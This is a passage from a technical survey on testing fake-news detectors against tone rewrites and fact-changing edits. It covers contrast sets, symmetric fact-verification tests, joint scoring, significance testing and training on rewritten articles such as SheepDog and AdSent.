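The same analysis raises a doubt about party reversal. Some names that occur only once or twice in the dataset, such as "Gore", made some of the most extreme contributions, while those of common names such as "Trump" averaged close to zero. A model could change its label because the new name is a cue, even if it has no information about who made the statement. Replacing "John Kerry" with "the Secretary of State", which would have kept the statement true at the time, would be a useful control.

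### True and false text by the same writer

These BERT classifiers had no training on edited text. By contrast, in their study of stylometry, Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Grover-Mega, a large model designed to recognise machine-written news, on examples of the manipulations used in the test.

For the first dataset, the researchers gave Grover's text generator CNN articles, each followed by a question, and had it write an answer. One question was who had appealed for dialogue and respect in a dispute over Argentine grain taxes. The correct answer was President Cristina Fernández, but Grover named one of her opponents. Annotators discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the others true or false. Since a language model wrote both the true and the false answers, the detector couldn't tell them apart by recognising machine-written text.

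The detector classified the answers with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Length explains part of the difference. An answer counted as false if it contained even one false statement, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy was 62%.

For the second dataset, the team deleted "not" or "no" from some sentences in *New York Times* articles and inserted the same number elsewhere, in places where a language model rated a negation as plausible. This kept the total number of negations the same, so the detector could not use it to identify altered articles. The detector's accuracy was 53% with two changes per article and 65% with either six or ten.

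The same kind of detector was 95% accurate at detecting whether a language model had added a single sentence to the end of a human-written article, so it could detect small differences. It was much less accurate at detecting whether a sentence was true.

Volunteers also judged about 100 examples from each dataset.

| Task | Detector's F1 | Human F1, text only | Human F1, with outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
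| Machine-written answers | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Two changed negations | 0.53 | 0.74 | – |

On the machine-written answers, a person with the same information as the detector did about as well as it did, and a different person who could look things up did much better. This suggests that the main obstacle was missing information, but each condition had only one person, so individual skill could explain some of the gap.

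For the second task, the researchers highlighted the negations. People still recognised only 59% of the modified articles, compared with 91% of the originals. The team examined the modified articles that people had missed and found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them. Edits meant to change the truth of an article therefore need their own check, because they can leave the truth unchanged, just as a change of tone can accidentally alter a fact.

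### Contrast sets and the symmetric test

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned such edits into a general method. A contrast set is a small group of inputs that closely resemble an original test item x but mostly have a different correct label. Formally, it is a sample of pairs (x', y') with d(x, x') < ε, where y' is the correct label of x', d measures distance and ε is a small limit. In practice, experts on the dataset judge what counts as close and write the edits without seeing any model's predictions. Each edit usually took them one to three minutes.

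The team built contrast sets for ten datasets, none about fake news, and measured *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which a model labels every item correctly, including the original. These are four of the results, in percent.

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does a statement support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
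| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

People scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so the edited reviews weren't inherently harder. The model's consistency on the reviews is about 78.0%, the lowest its two accuracies allow (93.8 + 84.2 − 100). If both accuracies apply to the same reviews, the model almost never misjudged both members of a pair. The two reviews in a pair have opposite labels, so getting exactly one right means giving both the same answer, and nearly all of the model's errors were therefore failures to change its answer.

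Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure reveals a flaw in the model, but success on a few edits doesn't show that it handles all the others.

Fact-checking systems that compare a claim with evidence allow a stricter experimental design. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that BERT could label claims from FEVER with 61.7% accuracy without seeing any evidence, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three labels. FEVER's writers had often created false claims by adding a negation, and 83% of the uses of "did not" in the training data were in claims labelled "refutes".

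To remove this shortcut, the team wrote a contrary claim and contrary evidence for each original pair, then combined them in all four ways.

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: he is an English actor | Supports | Refutes |
| Claim: he is an American actor | Refutes | Supports |

Each claim appears once with each label, so a rule that uses only the claim gets exactly half of the pairs right. The researchers made a *symmetric test set* of 956 pairs from 239 original ones. Two people checked 285 of the 956 and agreed with the labels 94% of the time. BERT's accuracy was 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs and 58.3% on the new ones. NSMN, a leading system at the time, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists later attempts to remove the bias through training, the best of which reached 66.25%.

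The labels in this test record whether the claim and evidence agree, not whether either is true. Tim Roth is English, but the claim that he is American counts as supported if the evidence describes him as American. A model that relies on its memory of his nationality would be marked wrong. This is sensible for a fact-checker, because facts change. Schuster and colleagues mention the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which became false in July 2019. VitaminC, a later dataset described in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), addresses this problem with pairs of similarly worded evidence, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it. Neither test can be used on a text-only detector, because such a detector has no evidence to compare the claim with.

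### When a classifier ignores too much

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that making a classifier more stable can make it worse at detecting real changes. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for an input x, and O(x) the label people would give it. Suppose the classifier is right about x, and x* differs from x by no more than ε.

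- In a *sensitivity* error, f(x*) ≠ f(x). The classifier changes its answer, on the assumption that the edit was too small to alter the correct label.
- In an *invariance* error, f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x). The correct label changes and the classifier's answer doesn't.

Ignoring harmless edits conflicts with detecting edits that change the correct label when the distance measure doesn't match what people care about. Some small edits then change the correct label, while some larger ones don't. If a developer trains the classifier to ignore edits up to a low limit, it may still react to larger, harmless ones. With a higher limit, it will also ignore small edits that matter.

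Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. One classifier was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 in the brightness of each pixel, but the proof assumed that such changes never turn one digit into another. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within that limit, and most people saw a different digit in 88% of them. The classifier's answers matched people's on only 12% of the 50. On a set of automatic edits that had changed people's answers, an ordinary classifier matched the new answers 51% of the time, while five classifiers designed for robustness matched them between 8% and 27% of the time.

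Counting changed words is an equally poor measure for news. A neutral rewrite can replace most of an article's words without affecting its truth, while adding a single "not" can reverse a claim. A detector trained to ignore any edit of up to 20 words would ignore the "not" but might still react to the rewrite. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

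A detector that checks claims against reliable records could ignore tone and still respond to the word "not", so the conflict is avoidable for tone. But developers can't assume that training for stability will produce such a detector. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls the two kinds of failure "fickle" and "obstinate", and describes itself as the first study of the trade-off between them in language models.

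### Scoring both kinds of edit together

A joint test uses at least three versions of each article. It is better to change the fact in the neutral version, because a cheerful version such as "Good news for Millhaven: the town library stayed shut" would sound odd.

| Version | Library item | Pool item |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Good news for Millhaven: the town library reopened on Monday. (real) | A bitter loss for Millhaven: the council will shut the town pool on Friday. (fake) |
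| Neutral | The town library in Millhaven reopened on Monday. (real) | The council in Millhaven will shut the town pool on Friday. (fake) |
| Neutral, with a changed fact | The town library in Millhaven stayed shut on Monday. (fake) | The council in Millhaven will keep the town pool open on Friday. (real) |

The joint score is the share of articles for which the detector gets all three versions right:

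J = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x) = y] × 1[f(t) = y] × 1[f(u) ≠ y].

The sum runs over all n articles. For each article, x is the original, y is its label, t is the neutral version and u is the version with the changed fact. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Detector | Original | Neutral | Changed fact | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "real" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
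| Calls gloomy items fake and all others real | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Calls library items real and pool items fake | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Checks the town's records | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The drop from original to neutral exposes only the detector that follows tone. The joint score also exposes the detectors that follow the topic or always give the same answer. Random guessing would average a joint score of 12.5%. The separate accuracies are still worth publishing because the joint score doesn't show what kind of mistake a detector makes.

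Most published studies don't report a joint score, the share of articles on which a detector gets both kinds of edit right, but readers can often work out its range. If the detector is right on fraction a of the edits that keep the label and fraction b of the edits that change the truth, the joint score is between a + b − 1 and the smaller of a and b.

A joint test also has to make fake articles true. *VeriTaS* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, does this for short claims. Two language models used the fact-checkers' explanations to correct about 32,000 misleading claims. Other models then rejected 23% of the corrected claims, for reasons such as being too specific or not being something people would want to share. Without this filter, a detector could learn to recognise the corrected claims by their style.

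Edits in the other direction can be just as easy to spot. *Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference* (2025) discarded a negated headline saying that a singer "does not die at age 70", because nobody would plausibly publish it. People should check both that an edit is plausible and that it has the intended effect. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) applies a similar two-sided design to scientific papers. Its annotators found that 90% of the edits meant to undermine a paper did so, and that 79% were minimal.

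### Tests of recent language models

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) gave language models real claims containing numbers, together with evidence. In one pair of edits, they wrote the number in words, either keeping its value ("12" became "twelve") or changing it ("12" became "fifteen"). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 213 originally true claims. The last column is the range calculated from the other two.

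| Model | Same value, answer "true" | Different value, answer "false" | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.0 | 86.4 | 63 to 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8 | 83.6 | 63 to 80 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 73.2 | 54 to 73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0 | 56.8 | 50 to 57 |

GPT-4o mini scores best on the edit that keeps the label and worst on the edit that changes the truth, because it is the most biased toward answering "true". A bias toward "false" can also make a model look better than it is. When the edit replaced a number with a range, Gemini rejected 93% of the ranges that excluded the correct value, the highest score of any model. But it accepted only 44% of the ranges that included the correct value, so it judged both versions correctly for at most 44% of the claims.

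The largest drops in the study came from replacing numbers with "#" signs. Aarnes and Setty required the answer "false" for these claims, and GPT-5 gave it for only 20% of them. But a claim with a hidden number is incomplete rather than false, so this result isn't good evidence of a weakness.

Images can supply the evidence that a text-only detector lacks. *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (2026) starts from 100 images that accompanied real news. With help from GPT-6.1 Sol, the researchers wrote a description of each image, then made four small edits to the description that contradicted the image and four that preserved the meaning. They tested their own new detector and a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which had 91.7% accuracy on ordinary items from the same dataset.

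| Edits | Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| 400 that preserve the meaning, accepted as real | 100% | 100% |
| 400 that contradict the image, detected as fake | 18.5% | 42.25% |
| Contradictions in at most 5% of the text | 15.2% | 35.8% |
| Contradictions in 10% to 20% of the text | 22.9% | 52.1% |

Neither detector failed any of the harmless edits, so an invariance test alone would have given both a perfect score. Their joint scores on the two kinds of edit therefore equal their scores on the contradictory edits, 18.5% and 42.25%. The new detector seems to use the images. When the researchers replaced them with plain grey ones, the average gap between its "fake" scores for contradictory and harmless edits shrank from 4.84 to 0.96. However, Qwen3-VL-8B is a small model, and the researchers edited specially written descriptions instead of the original news texts.

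*Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 6,798 machine-written fake articles. Some expanded a claim that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated false, and others altered a small detail of a true claim. The ranges cover two methods of polishing the articles. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash used a medium level of reasoning.

| Detector | False claim expanded, caught | True claim slightly altered, caught |
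|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 61% to 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 88% to 89% | 46% to 52% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 1% to 2% |

The newer models are far better than GPT-4o, but they still find small distortions much harder to detect than wholly false stories. This may be partly because Snopes had already debunked the false claims, so a model could have seen the verdicts in training, whereas the altered details were new.

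All the articles in these results are fake, so a detector that labelled everything "fake" would score 100%. The benchmark would become a joint test if Wang and colleagues added accurate articles about the same true claims, written by the same model.

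## What the scores measure, and how certain they are

A detector that labels everything "fake" has a drop of zero on any altered test set, so it looks perfectly robust. Identifying this failure requires more than one measure.

In the formulas below, x is an original article, t is its rewritten version, y is the correct label, f is the detector's label, and s is the detector's score for "fake". The last column uses the counts that Tahmasebi and colleagues published for LLaMA-3.1-8B on the 90 neutralised PolitiFact articles.

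| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered accuracy | A(t) = (1/n) Σ 1[f(t) = y] | How often is the detector right after the change? | 56 of 90, or 62.2% |
| Drop | A(x) − A(t) | How much worse did it get? | 74.4 − 62.2 = 12.2 points |
| Rate of prediction change | (1/n) Σ 1[f(t) ≠ f(x)] | How often does rewriting change its answer? | 19 of 90, or 21.1% |
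| Directed change | Share of correct answers in one class that become wrong | Which way do the answers move? | Fakes: 10 of 22. Real articles: 5 of 45 |
| Worst-group accuracy | Lowest accuracy for any combination of label and tone | What does it handle worst? | 35.6%, on neutral fakes |
| AUROC | P(s(fake) > s(real)) + ½ P(s(fake) = s(real)) | Does it still rank fake articles above real ones? | Not published |

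Label errors can't distort the rate of prediction change, but a detector that always gives the same answer has a rate of zero.

That detector scores badly on worst-group accuracy, which *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, calls the most common measure of robustness to them. In experiments on sentence pairs, Veitch and colleagues found that too strong a regulariser made the model give every pair the same answer, so its worst-group accuracy was 0.

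### A small drop can hide a poor detector

On the reversed PolitiFact set, SheepDog lost more points of macro-F1 than LLaMA-3.1-8B (11.48 against 4.92) but still scored higher. SheepDog is therefore the better choice of the two for manipulated articles.

A small drop in score can be misleading when a detector is weak. On GossipCop, LLaMA's macro-F1 fell by only 3.97 points, the smallest drop in that experiment. According to the published counts, it classified 900 of 1,584 articles correctly in their original form and 799 after they were reversed. Guessing would get about 792 right, so LLaMA's lead over guessing fell from about 108 correct answers to about 7.

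It is better to print the original and altered accuracy next to the score for guessing than to report only a ratio, which can make the damage look small. Singh and colleagues divide altered accuracy by original accuracy, so 1 means no damage. LLaMA's ratio on the reversed GossipCop set would be 0.89, which sounds harmless.

### Threshold shift and lost discrimination

Most detectors give each article a score and label it "fake" if the score is above a threshold, often 0.50. Rewriting the articles can hurt such a detector by moving all the scores in one direction, so that the threshold is in the wrong place, or by mixing up the scores of real and fake articles. In this invented example, both kinds of damage give the same macro-F1.

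| Version | Scores of four real articles | Scores of four fake articles | Macro-F1 at 0.50 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Every score 0.20 lower | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 | 73.3 | 1.00 |
| Two fakes now resemble real news | 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.20, 0.33, 0.80, 0.90 | 73.3 | 0.63 |

The detector misses two fakes in each altered version. In the second row, every fake article still scores higher than every real one, and a threshold of 0.30 would make all eight answers correct again. In the third row, no threshold would make more than six answers correct.

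AUROC distinguishes the two cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. For the same reason, it can make a detector look more usable than it is. Verma found that when the articles' topics changed, a simple classifier's AUROC stayed high but its precision fell from 99% to 70%. Resetting the threshold would have required labeled articles on the new topics, which a developer would not have in a real deployment. If some articles had been altered, the developer would also need to know which ones.

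Measuring the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is closer to practical use. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, reports the share of machine-written text that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of human writing. It treats this detection rate and AUROC as measures of different aspects of robustness.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that AUROC also does not measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual accuracy. To measure it, Singh and colleagues group predictions by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For LLaMA-3-8B on LUN, the average gap was 1.6 percentage points on the original articles and about 34 on the versions in publishers' styles.

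Psychologists have had the same problem when testing people. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn how misinformation spreads by producing it themselves. Early studies found that players trusted fake headlines less afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis which found that, in all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of all headlines and no better at telling true from false, which the results for fake headlines alone would not have shown.

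When a detector's scores aren't available, its results on real and fake articles can still suggest whether rewriting only shifted the scores. If it did, a detector that catches fewer fakes should also raise fewer false alarms. After neutralisation, LLaMA caught fewer fakes and raised more false alarms, which a shift in scores alone can't explain. On neutralised PolitiFact articles, SheepDog did better on fake articles and worse on real ones, which is consistent with a shift towards "fake". A different threshold might recover some of its lost points, but confirming that would require its scores.

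### A significance test for 90 articles

LLaMA's accuracy fell by 12.2 points, but it was tested on only 90 articles, so some of the fall could be due to chance. McNemar's test is the usual check when the same items are scored twice. It uses only the 19 articles on which LLaMA's correctness changed, because the other 71 provide no evidence about whether it got better or worse. Of those 19, 15 went from correct to wrong and 4 went from wrong to correct.

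Suppose that neutralisation makes no difference to the model's accuracy in the long run. Each of the 19 changes is then equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 4:

p = 2 × [C(19,0) + C(19,1) + C(19,2) + C(19,3) + C(19,4)] / 2¹⁹ = 2 × 5,036 / 524,288 = 0.019.

C(19,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 19 articles, and the factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. The fall is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

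The model missed the neutral versions of ten fake articles whose originals it had caught, and caught the neutral versions of four whose originals it had missed (p = 0.18). On real articles, it misclassified five neutral versions after classifying every original correctly, which left no room for improvement (p = 0.06). The model lost 13 points on fakes and 11 on real articles, about the same as overall. Each class has only 45 articles, so the non-significant result for fakes is not evidence that neutral fakes are as easy to catch as the originals.

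Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the same test to check whether a compressed language model has become less accurate. They warn against treating the two accuracies as independent, which usually makes the difference look less certain than it is. With b answers that became wrong and c that became right, the standard error of the drop is

√[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n.

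For LLaMA, this gives a standard error of 4.7 points and a 95% interval for the drop from about 3 to 21 points. If the two sets had contained different articles, the standard error would have been 6.9 points and the interval would have included zero.

The exact test is conservative with small samples. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the McNemar test in 9,595 scenarios. At a nominal 5% level, the exact version's false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7%. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false-positive rate stayed under 5% in every scenario, and it detected real differences more often than the exact version. For LLaMA, the mid-p version gives p-values of 0.012 overall and 0.12 for the fake articles.

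McNemar's test applies to accuracy but not to macro-F1. For F-scores, *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* recommends a randomisation test. The analyst swaps the "original" and "altered" predictions of randomly chosen articles, recalculates the drop, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed one. LLaMA has only 19 changed articles, so the analyst can try every combination of swaps. About 2% of them produce a macro-F1 difference as large as the observed 13.3 points, which agrees with the result of McNemar's test.

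Small test sets also miss real effects. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a benchmark can detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable drop = 2.80 × σ / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the change in correctness across articles. For a detector that changes its answers as often as LLaMA did, this is about 13 points with 90 articles and 3.3 points with GossipCop's 1,584. Detecting a drop of five points would take about 650 articles. Many of the differences of a few points that researchers have reported on PolitiFact are therefore too small to interpret one at a time.

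### Runs, rewrites and prompts

The p-value of 0.019 accounts for the choice of articles, but it is based on one set of rewrites and one run of the model, and a second run could give different counts. Tahmasebi and colleagues averaged ten runs in their other experiments but used a single run wherever they manipulated sentiment, because rewriting long articles and checking the facts took too long. They always picked the model's most probable answer, but this doesn't remove all variation. Kübler and colleagues explain that rounding errors, which can vary with the hardware, the software, or even the other requests processed at the same time, can change a model's output.

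Trained detectors also vary because each training run starts from different random numbers. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained each of several language models ten times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on standard tests hardly differed between runs, but on a test of reasoning about numbers, the best and worst runs were ten points apart.

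The explanation applies to altered test sets too. Let cᵢ be 1 if the detector is right about article i and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of accuracy between runs is

Var(A) = (1/n²) × [Σ Var(cᵢ) + Σ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)],

where the second sum covers every pair of different articles. In a varied test set, errors on different articles are mostly unrelated and the second sum is small. In a test set whose items all share one feature, a small difference between training runs can change many answers at once. Zhou, Nie and their team found that this second sum accounted for most of the instability. A neutralised set gives every article the same tone, so a detector that happens to lean slightly more towards "real" after one training run could miss many neutral fakes together. One training run is therefore weaker evidence on an altered set than on the original.

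The rewriter also adds variation, as when SheepDog's accuracy on PolitiFact differed by 4.4 points between "joy" and "happiness". Rewriting each article several times would help measure this variation but wouldn't increase the sample size, because 90 articles in four styles are still only 90 articles. Singh and colleagues correctly calculate a separate interval for each of the four sets instead of pooling them.

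Articles about the same event may not be independent either. When Kotawala grouped a language-model benchmark's questions by subject, the number of pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten that the benchmark couldn't reliably separate rose from four of nine to six. A news dataset with many stories about one celebrity divorce could have the same problem.

The detector's prompt is another source of uncertainty. Tahmasebi and colleagues tried several prompts during development and kept the most effective one, but they don't report the other prompts' results or say which articles they used to compare them. If they chose the prompt for its high score on the original test articles, that score is probably slightly too high by chance, which would make the drop look too large.

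### Choosing the hardest version on the test set

Tahmasebi and colleagues tried three tones. On PolitiFact, the exact McNemar p-values are 0.09 for positive versions, 0.42 for negative and 0.019 for neutral. Running three tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by three. This raises the neutral result to 0.058, just above the usual limit of 0.05. With the mid-p version of the test, the corrected value would be 0.035. When the choice of test version can change the conclusion, the analyst should make it before seeing the data.

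The GossipCop results are better evidence on this question than choosing one test over another. Neutralisation made 209 correct answers wrong and 140 wrong answers correct, with a p-value of about 0.0002, so neutral rewriting does lower this model's accuracy.

The PolitiFact data don't show that neutral text is the hardest of the three tones for the model overall. It classified 56 neutral articles correctly, compared with 58 positive and 62 negative ones. Tahmasebi and colleagues didn't publish which articles these were, but their counts limit the possible overlap. The lowest p-value from any possible overlap is 0.80 for neutral against positive and 0.29 for neutral against negative. The model does miss more neutral fakes than negative ones. It caught 16 neutral fakes and 30 negative ones, and p is below 0.01 for every possible overlap.

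The researchers chose neutral text as their standard attack because of these scores, then reported further results on the same test articles. This choice can exaggerate the damage. Suppose three tones were equally hard, each with a true accuracy of 65%. On 90 articles, each measured accuracy would typically be off by about five points. If these errors were independent, the lowest of the three would be about four points too low on average. All three versions retell the same stories, so the real bias is probably smaller. The bias applies most directly to LLaMA, whose results determined the choice, and less to the other detectors.

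Singh and colleagues make a similar choice in their headline result, reporting each model's lowest accuracy across the four style sets for each dataset. LLaMA-3-8B scored 33% on its hardest PolitiFact set but averaged about 45% over the four. The 33% is still significantly worse than guessing after a correction for four tests (p is about 0.01), but Mistral-7B's 37% is not (corrected p is about 0.06). On the two larger datasets, the scores are so far below 50% that the correction makes no difference.

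PolitiFact's 360 training articles would have been enough to choose among three tones for a model not trained on them, before anyone opened the test set. If a detector was trained on those articles, the designer would first have to hold some out of training to make that choice.

### What to report

A study of an altered test set should publish at least the following:

- The number of real and fake articles that went from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and stayed the same. Readers can calculate every measure in the first table from these counts, apart from AUROC.
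- Original and altered scores side by side, with the score that guessing would get.
- AUROC, the threshold and how the researchers set it, if the detector produces scores.
- A 95% interval for the drop, calculated from paired predictions.
- The number of training runs, rewrites per article and detector prompts, with the spread of scores for each.
- Results for every tone, style and prompt that the researchers tried, including those they dropped.
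- The articles they used to choose the final variant.
- The rewritten texts and the prediction for each one.

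## Whether training on altered articles gives wider robustness

Adding rewritten articles to a detector's training data usually raises its score on test articles that a language model has rewritten in a similar way. There is much less evidence that this training helps with other attributes, other datasets or writers who adapt to the detector.

### How SheepDog's training works

Wu and colleagues trained SheepDog on three versions of each article: the original, one that sounds like a reliable source and one that sounds like an unreliable source. GPT-3.5 wrote the reliable version in an "objective and professional" or "neutral" tone and the unreliable one in an "emotionally triggering" or "sensational" tone, chosen at random. A RoBERTa model then learned to minimise the sum of three losses:

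L = L_news + L_style + L_attr.

- L_news is the usual cross-entropy loss on the original article.
- L_style is a consistency loss. It compares the prediction for each rewritten version with the prediction for the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when all three predictions match.
- L_attr trains a second output layer to predict which of four problems an article has: no credible sources, inconsistency with reputable sources, false or misleading information, or biased opinion. GPT-3.5 supplied these rationales for the fake articles, and the researchers recorded "none" for every real one.

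The consistency loss contains no information about truth. A detector that gave every article the same prediction would have a consistency loss of zero, and only the other two losses prevent that outcome. The rationales also provide less information about content than their names suggest. No real article has one, so a detector can predict rationales fairly well by repeating its real-or-fake prediction.

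Removing SheepDog's components one at a time shows that most of its robustness comes from the rewritten articles. The table gives macro-F1 on set A, where real articles are in the style of the *National Enquirer* and fake ones are in the style of CNN.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | 80.99 | 74.45 | 85.63 |
| Without rationales | 80.73 | 73.74 | 84.83 |
| Without rewritten articles | 76.71 | 70.98 | 53.27 |
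| Ordinary RoBERTa | 76.17 | 71.00 | 52.47 |

Training on the rewritten articles adds 32 points on LUN and about 4 on the other two datasets, while the rationales add less than one point on each of the three. SheepDog also scored at least as high as RoBERTa on the original articles, with 93 against 82 on LUN, so the extra robustness didn't lower its ordinary accuracy.

Removing the rewritten articles also removes the consistency loss, so the ablation can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show whether the varied styles matter or whether any extra versions would help as much. UDA, the BERT detector trained on articles translated into another language and back, is a partial control for this. On LUN's set A, UDA scored 62, compared with 80 for a BERT version of SheepDog and 54 to 56 for ordinary BERT. On PolitiFact, UDA scored 78, SheepDog 81 and ordinary BERT 72. Varied styles therefore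 account for most of the gain on LUN, but back-translation alone provides more than half of it on PolitiFact.

### How similar the training and test rewrites are

GPT-3.5 wrote both SheepDog's training rewrites and the test rewrites, so the detector might have become robust only to GPT-3.5's writing style. Wu and colleagues checked this by using LLaMA2-13B to write the training rewrites instead. SheepDog then scored 81.87 on LUN's set A, 29 points above RoBERTa, compared with a 33-point lead when GPT-3.5 wrote both. Using the same model for both sets of rewrites therefore explains only a small part of SheepDog's advantage.

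The tone of the training rewrites matters more. These are the scores on LUN's set A when the training data contained only one reliable and one unreliable tone:

| | "Emotionally triggering" | "Sensational" |
|---|---|---|
| "Objective and professional" | 77.42 | 86.18 |
| "Neutral" | 76.77 | 85.55 |

Switching between the two sober tones changes the score by less than a point, but using "sensational" instead of "emotionally triggering" raises it by about nine points. This is probably because sensational articles are closer to the *National Enquirer* style of the real articles in set A. All four combinations beat every ordinary detector, but choosing the weaker adjective would have lost over a quarter of the benefit. On PolitiFact and GossipCop, where the gains were small, the choice made little difference.

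### How much of AdSent's stability is built in

Tahmasebi and colleagues built their detector, AdSent, by fine-tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B only on neutralised articles. AdSent also rewrites every new article to neutralise it before classifying it.

The second step makes AdSent stable almost by definition. AdSent's answer for an article x is f(N(x)), where N(x) is the neutralised version of the article and f is the fine-tuned model. If x' is a cheerful rewrite of x and the neutraliser works perfectly, N(x') equals N(x), so AdSent gives both articles the same answer whatever f has learned. It would be just as stable if f labelled articles by the first letter of the headline, provided the neutraliser produced the same headline for both.

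Neutralising the PolitiFact articles a second time hardly changed the untrained LLaMA-3.1-8B's score. With AdSent's input step, the untrained model would therefore show almost no drop, but only because its score on ordinary articles would already have fallen from 72.7 to 59.3. Fine-tuning makes AdSent accurate. AdSent scored 89.90 on the original PolitiFact articles and 87.76 on the neutralised ones, a difference of two articles out of 90. It scored about 78 on neutralised GossipCop articles.

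The table below gives macro-F1 scores on PolitiFact and shows which comparisons are missing. In each pair, the first number is for the original test articles and the second is for the neutralised ones.

| Training of LLaMA-3.1-8B | Article classified as it arrives | Article neutralised first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 → 59.3 | 59.3 → about 59 |
| Original articles | Not reported | Not reported |
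| Neutralised articles | Not reported | 89.9 → 87.8 |

The middle row would show how much ordinary fine-tuning achieves. The empty cell in the bottom row would show whether training on neutral text makes the model itself less sensitive to tone, rather than just keeping tone out of its input.

AdSent also scored between 84.38 and 87.74 on Wu and colleagues' four style sets, although its training included no publisher styles. This is evidence of transfer to another attribute, but neutralising an article probably removes much of its tabloid or newsroom style, so part of this robustness is built in too. Each of the four sets contains both tabloid-style real articles and mainstream-style fake ones, so each score covers both kinds of disguise. Tahmasebi and colleagues' mistaken description of the sets might suggest that a score covers only one.

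### The base model and the training

AdSent beat SheepDog by four or five articles out of 90 on each style set. Tahmasebi and colleagues credit AdSent's training on neutral text, but AdSent is built on a model with 8 billion parameters and SheepDog on one with roughly a hundred million. AdSent may also have done better because the larger model contains more information about the stories or processes long articles better.

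The fairest comparisons keep the base model fixed, and Wu and colleagues report four of these on set A. The first three models received SheepDog's full training, while the fourth, LLaMA2-13B, was only fine-tuned with or without the rewritten articles.

| Base model | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 76.17 → 80.99 | 71.00 → 74.45 | 52.47 → 85.63 |
| BERT | 72.31 → 81.37 | 68.98 → 73.54 | 53.97 → 80.36 |
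| DeBERTa | 74.57 → 81.10 | 70.95 → 73.89 | 53.33 → 82.58 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 36.96 → 44.44 | 47.83 → 56.06 | 34.31 → 42.22 |

Training on rewritten articles helped every model on every dataset. Size alone did not make a model robust, since LLaMA2-13B was by far the largest of the four and the least robust, even after this training. However, it is an old model, and it was trained for only one pass over its training articles, compared with five for AdSent and SheepDog.

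The results were less convincing when GPT-3.5 was given examples in its prompt. With one real and one fake example, it scored 38.57 on PolitiFact's set A. Adding restyled versions of both examples raised this to 41.76, but adding two more ordinary articles instead raised it to 42.35. The two methods scored within half a point of each other on GossipCop and LUN. The improvement may therefore have come from having more examples rather than from their varied styles.

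### Searching for harder rewrites

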